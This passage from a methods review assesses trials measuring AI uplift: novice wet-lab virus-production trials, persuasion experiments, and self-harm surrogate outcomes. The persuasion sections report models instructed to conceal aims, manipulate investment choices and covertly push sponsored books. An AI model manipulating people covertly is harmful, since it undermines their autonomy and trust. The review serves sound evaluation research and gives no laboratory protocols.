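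None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI arm also completed it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from AI and did not correct for the number of tasks they tested. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

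Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model's ratio is higher because the model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the AI arm's lead on four tasks raises the estimate for the three together. That is reasonable if AI helps generally, but not if it helps with some tasks and hinders others.

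### Too few people finished

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet arm and 40.4% in the AI arm, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per arm. They assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, which was accurate. But they assumed 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production, and the actual rates were 18.4% and 11.8%.

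With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. A trial like this would therefore miss a near doubling of the success rate about two times in three. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to 17.4%, the power was 73%. Detecting the smaller rise with 80% power would take about 400 people per arm, by the formula for comparing two proportions. The trial had fewer than a fifth as many per arm and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

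The result is evidence against very large effects. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to the 40.4% that the investigators planned for, the risk ratio would have been about 6, far above the upper limit of 2.62. The result provides little evidence about moderate effects, and the direction of the difference would have reversed if two more people in the AI arm had finished.

### Completing the sequence or making progress

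Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks that followed micropipetting into 22 steps. The AI arm did better on all but the final step of DNA assembly. Active Site divides the work differently in its summary and reports that the AI arm did better on 16 of 17 steps. In a model of how far each participant progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

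This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the 22 steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. Some steps also required little skill. The first step in each task was to report having started, and an early step in three of the tasks was to request materials, whether or not they were correct. In DNA assembly, the AI arm made its first request sooner than the internet arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

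For virus production, the comparison between the arms depended on the measure. About the same share of each arm reached the registered milestone, which was based on how many cells had taken up the supplied DNA (13.0% of the AI arm and 13.2% of the internet arm). Success depended on how much virus participants produced, and 18.2% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 11.8% of the internet arm. Some participants in the AI arm therefore succeeded without reaching the milestone. In the list of 22 steps, Hong and colleagues replaced the milestone with a lower threshold, and the AI arm did better on it.

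A trial that stopped at virus production would have reported a promising risk ratio of 1.54. But of the 14 people in the AI arm who produced the virus, only 4 (28.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the internet arm, 5 of 9 (55.6%) did. Multiplying the ratio for this one task by the ratio of these shares gives the result for the whole sequence:

1.54 × (28.6% ÷ 55.6%) = 0.79

With so few people, the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance. Still, the result shows how a lead on one task can disappear when people have to complete all the necessary tasks.

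Completing the sequence is closer to the target outcome, since someone who fails at any core task cannot make a virus by this route. Progress through the steps can be measured more precisely, because many more people make some progress than finish. Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even when people don't finish, because those who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. The trial was limited to eight weeks for practical reasons, and an attacker might have a year.

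This argument assumes that a person who reaches a late step with AI's help is as likely to finish as someone who got there without it. That is Prentice's independence condition for a valid surrogate, and nine completions are far too few to test it. The progress results are a good reason to run a longer trial, but they don't justify reading the primary outcome as evidence of uplift.

The completion rate mainly reflects AI's effect on the strongest participants, while progress through the steps reflects its effect on more typical ones. Five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm completed both virus production and DNA assembly. Only about two in each arm would have done so if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, which suggests that a small group of able participants accounted for most of the completions. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning also predicted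 success at cell culture. The effect on the strongest participants may matter more for an attack that only a few people would ever attempt.

### What the tasks left out

The investigators left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they also made some of the remaining work easier. The DNA task was simpler than similar work in a real project, and participants could send their products for analysis and get results within a day. The virus participants made cannot replicate on its own and is generally considered easier to produce than influenza.

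Participants also did not have to join the steps together. For safety, the investigators used unrelated materials in different tasks, so that participants could not combine them into something dangerous.

Most of these omissions made the work easier, yet only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, which is reassuring. But the trial may have underestimated uplift, because it left out tasks such as choosing equipment and planning a long project, where AI might help more than it does at the bench.

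The trial also studied only beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. Experts already have the manual skills that novices lack, so a little more knowledge might be enough to make a new project possible. Righetti agrees that trials of experts are needed, but warns in his post for METR that they will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

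### Smaller laboratory trials

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of the laboratory with no experience of this kind of work and randomly gave five of them ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Participants had three days to put a gene into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein and prepare a sample for analysis, and anyone who failed could try again.

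On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI passed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had passed. The investigators found the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. The risk ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the measure. Even the largest difference is weak evidence, because if AI had no effect and four of the ten people passed, at least three of the four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time by chance.

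The protein test also showed that the daily checks were imperfect surrogates. Seven people passed the checks on all three days, but two of them had made no detectable protein. The results after two attempts are harder to interpret because they combine the effects of AI with those of the advice experts gave to participants who were stuck.

In early test runs, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it distracted them and repeatedly told them to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake like this can waste hours of laboratory work or lead a novice to improvise unsafely. ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed the work down.

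Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer many measurements to a single significance test because people differ widely in aptitude and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. They recommend dividing a protocol into segments and letting every participant attempt each segment, even after failing the previous one. Investigators would record mistakes and timings as well as success. Knowing where AI helps could suggest safeguards, such as having models refuse to give instructions for particular equipment.

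In the Active Site trial, participants who failed at cell culture could not attempt virus production. Dividing the work into segments would have removed this weakness. But a trial with many measurements and no primary outcome lets investigators emphasise whichever result they prefer. The Los Alamos results could support a claim that AI triples success or a claim that AI increases it by a third. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by registering one primary outcome and reporting the other measures alongside it.

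Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift is easy to see. This works only if AI enables a substantial number of people to succeed. When almost everyone fails in both arms, as with the core tasks in the Active Site trial, detecting a difference requires a larger trial or a finer measure.

Anthropic had the opposite problem in a 2024 pilot. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. If the control group can already do the work, AI has little room to improve results, so the pilot could not show whether AI would help with harder tasks.

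The UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has also studied novices in laboratories. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". The institute's public report does not give detailed results. Without a success rate for a control group, readers cannot tell whether the novices needed AI to do the work.

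### How much tacit knowledge matters

The results of the Active Site trial are the strongest evidence that practical skill is a major barrier. The participants had capable models with no safety classifiers, a full set of equipment and eight weeks, yet few could produce a virus. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, or judging their health by eye, better than text does. *Measuring skill-based uplift* also treats skill as one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

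Anthropic makes the best-known argument on the other side. It divides tacit knowledge into skills that are hard to put into words and parts of a procedure that experienced people know but do not write down. It suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, because even the internet group did well in its pilot. It acknowledges that a pilot with eight people doing fairly basic work cannot settle the question.

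The Active Site trial also provides some support for Anthropic's view. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, even though the task is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. DNA assembly was much harder, and part of the difficulty was intellectual. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and unsuitable materials. It was the only one of the five tasks in which the AI arm did worse than the internet arm, although the investigators had assumed when planning the trial that AI would help most with it, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%.

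These results suggest that the dispute combines the question of how hard the work is for a novice with the question of how much AI helps. The control group's success rate measures the first, and the difference between the arms measures the second. Videos may teach a beginner enough to grow cells, in which case tacit knowledge is a modest barrier that AI does little to lower further. A null result is reassuring only if the control group mostly fails. In Anthropic's pilot, the novices could do the work with or without AI, so the absence of uplift is weak evidence about whether the work itself is a barrier to an attacker.

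How much a better model would help novices also depends on why they fail. A more accurate model could help if the earlier model chose the wrong piece of DNA, but more knowledge of biology may not help much if most novices fail because they lack manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but still struggled to design a complete construct. This fits the errors in the Active Site trial and suggests that its low completion rate was partly due to the models' limits.

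### Why the gains on paper did not carry over

Trials that scored written work, with models from the same period, found large effects. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, a task closer to the laboratory work in the Active Site trial. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In the Active Site trial, the corresponding odds ratios ranged from about 0.8 to 1.8 across the five tasks, and the ratio for the core sequence was about 0.8.

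Low power cannot explain the whole gap. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the AI arm would have completed them. That would be 3.8 times the rate in the internet arm, a ratio well outside the confidence interval. The comparison is still inexact because the trials used different people and tasks. A better test would give the same participants both the written and the practical tasks.

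The UK institute confirmed in a laboratory that selected written protocols were feasible, to check whether its scoring was sound. This makes the scores more credible than those of an attack plan that nobody can test, but a feasible protocol can still be too difficult for a beginner to follow.

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap. One is that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are to novices, because experts write the questions and a novice may not know what to ask. Participants' opinions are consistent with this. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

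Their other explanation is that participants did not use the models as well as they could have (poor elicitation). Although people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Righetti, writing for METR, adds that users may take a long time to learn to use AI well, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. If so, the trial underestimated what the same models could eventually do for a novice.

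The usage data do not clearly support this explanation. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people who are struggling have more questions to ask, so heavy use may reflect difficulty as well as skill, and this could hide a real benefit. Investigators could separate the two by randomly assigning some of the AI arm to several weeks of training with the models before the laboratory work.

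## Persuasion trials and the step from attitude to behaviour

In the biology trials, investigators chose the goal and tested whether AI helped participants reach it. Persuasion trials test whether AI can change what people believe or want to do. The harm that motivates these trials might be an election won by deception, a fraud or an act of violence, but most of them use a survey question to measure the outcome.

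### Attitudes before and after a conversation

Participants usually begin by rating their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group talks to an AI about something neutral or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which investigators often adjust for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise. An effect of 10 points could mean everyone moved by 10 points or one person in ten moved by 100.

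*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points. Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

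In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the leading candidates in conversations with 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The conversations took place before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the American effect at nearly four points, well above that of a typical campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, voters who had favoured the other side moved by about 10 points. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained when the investigators contacted participants again weeks later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not recur in a real campaign.

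In a well-known earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model argued against the theory. Belief in it fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

All three studies rely on what participants told the investigators. Lin and colleagues also report effects on voting likelihood and vote choice, but ballots are secret, so nobody can check whom a participant voted for.

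### Debaters, canvassers and real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders and includes one outcome that cost participants money. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy questions.

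| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The investigators tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

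AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the investigators limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI system that had to write short posts might therefore be no more persuasive than a good debater.

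The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The investigators recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Each of the 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

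The AI's effect on attitudes was about 1.9 times the canvassers' effect, and its effect on donations was 3.2 times theirs. A trial that measured only attitudes would have shown that the AI was more persuasive but understated its advantage in raising donations. The difference between the two ratios may arise partly because the investigators told the AI to emphasise facts about the issue in the attitude experiments and to explain what a donation achieves in the donation experiment.

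In September 2026 the investigators contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable.

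### How well attitudes predict acts

Psychologists have doubted since the 1930s that survey answers predict behaviour. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, only one of which turned them away. About six months later he wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no.

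LaPiere's 1934 study has obvious weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, and a letter about unknown Chinese guests is different from a polite couple who arrive with a white professor. Even so, the survey predicted far more discrimination than he saw.

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies that had measured both attitudes and behaviour. The correlations were often near zero and rarely above 0.30, so attitudes seldom accounted for more than 9% of the variation in behaviour. The average correlation was higher, at 0.38, in Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies. Attitudes predict behaviour better when the question is about the specific act. For example, people's attitudes to giving £1 to Save the Children this afternoon should predict that donation better than their attitudes to charity in general.

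Those correlations show whether individuals with a certain attitude tend to act on it, but interpreting a persuasion trial requires knowing how behaviour changes when someone's attitude is changed. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in a 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that changed their intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so a medium-to-large change in intentions produced a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

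Webb and Sheeran's result comes closer to the standard for surrogates in medicine, because it compares the effects of randomised treatments. It supports a rough rule that behaviour changes about half as much as intentions. However, attitudes are a step further from behaviour than intentions are, and two averages cannot show whether the treatments that change intentions most also change behaviour most. Daniel O'Keefe examined a related question in 2013, using 29 meta-analyses of 13 ways to vary a persuasive message. He concluded that the relative persuasiveness of different kinds of message was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If this held for AI, investigators could measure attitudes to find out which models and methods are most dangerous.

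### Attitudes and acts in the same trial

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The AI had instructions not to reveal its aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation.

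In the first experiment, AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. In the second, the share rose by 19.7 points, while average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Signing and support therefore moved in the same direction in the comparison between AI persuasion and no persuasion.

Ways of persuading that had larger effects on support did not reliably have larger effects on signing. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, each of which can be treated as a small trial with its own effect on support and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these combinations and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Medical researchers look for this trial-level association in a surrogate, and here it was close to zero.

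Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Random error in the estimated effects also biases a correlation towards zero. The data from the first experiment can reject a very strong relation, but not a moderate one.

Supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. Some strategies did not significantly change support but still increased signing by at least 16 points. A trial that measured only attitudes would have reported a null result for these strategies and missed their effect on behaviour.

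Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different processes. In their petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who did. A supporter has little room to agree more strongly but may never have thought of signing a petition.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also measured both beliefs and acts, in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one side, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then asked them to agree in principle to a step such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser, and to commit money from their bonus.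 The table gives the odds ratios for a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, compared with the cards.

| Subject | Changed sides | Took a step in principle | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Food supplement | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

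AI changed minds more than it changed behaviour on all three topics. Among people who initially held the opposing view on the investment question, 65% switched after talking to the AI and 35% after reading the cards. But of everyone in the AI group, 62% then invested their bonus, compared with 52% in the card group, and 20% asked to see a financial adviser, compared with 17%.

The three subjects rank in the same order for changed minds and for money, but this is only weak evidence for attitudes as a surrogate. With three subjects, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Differences in the quality of the comparison cards could also produce the match. Akbulut and colleagues found that the supplement cards, which took the form of focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive, and a stronger comparison makes AI look weaker on every outcome.

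The results also count against a surrogate that is easier to measure, the amount of manipulative language a model produces. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when its instructions called for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when they did not. People were about equally likely to change their minds or act in the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

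How convincing people find an AI is another poor guide to its influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants divided a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT rated its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than other participants rated human advice. Yet they gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for people with a human adviser and £30.40 for people with no adviser, and none of these differences was statistically significant. ChatGPT was told to advise, not to persuade, and it mostly endorsed what people already planned to do, so the trial does not contradict the large effect on donations to Save the Children, where the AI was trying to raise money.

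*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that GPT-4o changed attitudes 41% more in conversation than with a written message. Two further studies measured intentions instead. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports no such advantage for people's willingness to share false claims. In the combined results from India, Singapore and the United States, a chatbot reduced willingness by 0.12 standard deviations and a static text by 0.11. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a chatbot did not raise people's intentions to be screened significantly more than a single AI-written message. The advantage of conversation over text may therefore be specific to attitudes, although neither study recorded what people later shared or whether they were screened.

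### Answers that please the researcher

Participants in a paid study can often guess what the investigators hope to find. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy may raise their rating out of politeness. A control group that talked about recycling gets no such hint, so a higher rating given out of politeness would look like persuasion. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is less vulnerable to this problem because participants in both groups heard the same side of the argument.

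There is good evidence that participants in online surveys usually change their answers little to match what they think researchers expect. In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to give the expected answer had no consistent effect. But these participants read short texts, so the finding may not apply to people who have spent several minutes with a partner who kept answering their objections.

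Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness cannot easily explain effects that last for months in the debater and canvasser experiments. This argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been real changes that faded or answers that participants never believed, and the follow-up cannot distinguish between the two.

The best evidence that politeness does not explain persuasion results comes from a trial in which most people did not notice the persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or an AI assistant. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With an assistant instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, although only 22.3%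 of its users reported any bias. People who did not notice the persuasion could not have been choosing sponsored books to please the investigators.

Measuring behaviour does not fully solve the problem. A participant who donates part of a £1 bonus does so immediately after an appeal, with money the investigators supplied a few minutes earlier. The nonprofits and investment funds in Google DeepMind's trials were fictitious, so those trials recorded what people did when they believed the organisations were real. Signing a real petition with one's own name is stronger evidence, but the control group had talked about an unrelated subject, so part of the effect may come from drawing attention to the petition. A leaflet might have produced some of the same increase, and the similar results of all eight strategies fit this explanation.

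### From a petition to a harmful act

Signing a petition is quick and legal, and most people would be comfortable telling a friend about it. A violent attack or a serious fraud takes planning and risks prison, and nearly everyone would think it wrong. No AI persuasion trial has tested whether AI can persuade people to commit such acts, so the available evidence is about how persuasion weakens as acts become harder.

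AI's persuasive effect does seem to weaken as the behaviour becomes more demanding. In the first petition experiment, AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points but donations by only 4.9% of the participant's bonus. It also raised the number of clicks in a tedious fundraising task by 2.3 out of 100, but this gain was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. In the cancer screening study, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points and their intention to have a colonoscopy, which is far more unpleasant, by 4.2. Salvi and colleagues found that AI changed which book people chose but not how many preferred their book to a dollar in cash. These outcomes use different scales, and each comparison has other possible explanations, but none suggests that AI can induce demanding acts as readily as easier ones.

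People also have inhibitions about harming someone that they don't have about donating. Nearly all of LaPiere's hotelkeepers accepted the Chinese couple who arrived in person, but most of those who later answered his letter said they would refuse Chinese guests. If hostile attitudes often don't lead to hostile acts, a survey of attitudes will overstate the danger of an AI that spreads hostility.

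Experiments with small wrongs show that the inhibitions can fail. Margarita Leib and others tested advice that encouraged people to lie about a die roll for extra pay. Maier and colleagues note that the advice increased dishonesty whether a person or an AI had written it. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments tested a much more serious wrong. In the version he published in 1963, 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Many protested and were visibly distressed, which suggests that they acted under pressure without coming to approve of what they were doing. A survey of their attitudes to hurting strangers would probably not have revealed the danger. Milgram's outcome was itself a surrogate, since nobody received the shocks, and critics have argued that some participants suspected this.

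Average effects are a particularly poor guide to acts that very few people commit. Suppose that willingness to commit some violent act follows a bell curve, and that only people above a very high threshold, one in 100,000, act. If AI shifted everyone by 0.15 standard deviations, which was the average change in support in the second petition experiment, the number of people above the threshold would nearly double. For something that 50% of people do, the same shift would raise the share to 56%. It is unknown whether people near the threshold would respond like everyone else, and a trial would need about 2.35 million people per arm to detect the doubling.

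The opposite pattern is also possible, where AI has no effect on most people and a large effect on a few. If AI moved one person in 1,000 by 50 points towards approving of violence, the average would rise by 0.05 points, far too little for any of these trials to detect. In the debater experiments, AI outperformed humans in 45 of the 49 groups the investigators examined, so its advantage was not confined to one kind of person. But those groups were large sections of the public, such as people with particular political views, so an unusual reaction in a handful of people would not show up in the results.

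The petition results are a reason to study sympathisers first. If AI mainly moves people to act on views they already hold, it may be most dangerous with people who already approve of violence but have not acted. An attitude survey would show little change in them. Someone using AI to recruit attackers could also talk to very many people and continue only with those who respond, whereas a trial's average effect includes everyone who does not.

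Nearly all the evidence comes from trials in which each person had a single conversation, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may have hundreds. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survived until the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points. Some of the change seems to fade more slowly than this, since 14% of AI's effect on attitudes remained in the follow-up after a median of ten months, so repeated conversations might build up a larger effect. But each conversation might have less effect than the last as people hear familiar arguments. Investigators could test this by randomly assigning people to one conversation or to many, and measuring both attitudes and behaviour at each stage.

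## Self-harm studies that measure thoughts, mood and chatbot replies

Persuasion researchers can ask people to sign a petition or give away a pound, but self-harm has no harmless version for a trial to use. Researchers therefore measure suicidal thoughts, mood or the chatbot's replies. Drug regulators faced the same problem two decades ago, when they investigated whether antidepressants endanger young people.

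### What the antidepressant trials counted

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials that had randomly assigned about 4,400 children and adolescents to an antidepressant or a placebo. The trials mainly measured symptoms such as low mood, so most information about suicidal events came from side-effect reports. Specialists at Columbia University classified these reports for the FDA without knowing which patients had received a drug.

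According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, about 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), although only one trial found a significant increase on its own. Nobody died by suicide, but this is weak reassurance. If half of the patients took a drug, the absence of deaths among them is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 730 over the few weeks of treatment. The trials also had few patients in serious danger, because investigators usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal (*Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*).

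The FDA put its most serious type of warning, a boxed warning, on antidepressants for young people, but researchers still disagree about what the evidence meant. The FDA's count combined suicidal thoughts with suicidal acts. A British analysis found that suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and self-harm each tended to be more common with the drugs, but none of the three increases was statistically significant on its own. The questionnaires that patients completed during the trials the FDA reviewed showed no increase in suicidal thinking. The questionnaires may have missed brief crises between appointments, or patients on a drug may have become more willing to mention thoughts they already had.

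Researchers also disagree about whether the warning saved lives, and both sides have relied on surrogates. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* asks whether it did more harm than good, since people can also die because their depression is badly treated. *Duty to Warn* argues that the warning is justified, and notes that observational research cannot control for everything else that affects patients. In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues reported that after the warnings, antidepressant use fell and one type of hospital visit, which they used as a proxy for suicide attempts, became more common among adolescents. Deaths by suicide did not change, and critics objected that the proxy was poor.

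The size of the increase is also uncertain. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites an analysis in which the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or attempts in one extra patient for every 143 treated, while one in eight benefited. Converting those figures into lives lost or saved would require knowing how often such thoughts lead to death and how many deaths better mood prevents.

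When the FDA pooled trials of antidepressants in adults, the drugs appeared to raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 25 but lower it in people over 65. A result from middle-aged chatbot users may therefore not apply to teenagers.

### How well suicidal thoughts predict suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies that tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved in 50 years.

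McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, looked at whether people who express suicidal thoughts later die by suicide. Across 71 studies, the odds of suicide were 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed such thoughts. Of the people who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when asked or assessed earlier (the sensitivity). Of those who did not die by suicide, 86% had not expressed such thoughts (the specificity). Among people who expressed suicidal thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years (the positive predictive value).

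Outside psychiatric care, which is where most people use chatbots, the sensitivity was 22%, the specificity 96% and the positive predictive value 0.3%. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 100,000 die by suicide over ten years, which corresponds to an annual rate of one in 10,000. With that sensitivity and specificity, the group divides as follows:

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
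| Expressed suicidal thoughts | 22 | 3,996 | 4,018 |
| Did not express them | 78 | 95,904 | 95,982 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 180 people with suicidal thoughts died by suicide, so treating these thoughts as a warning would produce a false alarm more than 99% of the time. Specificity was high, but suicide was so rare that the 4% of other people who had suicidal thoughts far outnumbered the 22% of people who had them and died by suicide. Even a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise 11 false alarms for every death it predicted. People who are falsely flagged may still need help, and McHugh and colleagues argue that clinicians should keep asking about suicidal thoughts because such thoughts are a sign of distress, whether or not they predict death.

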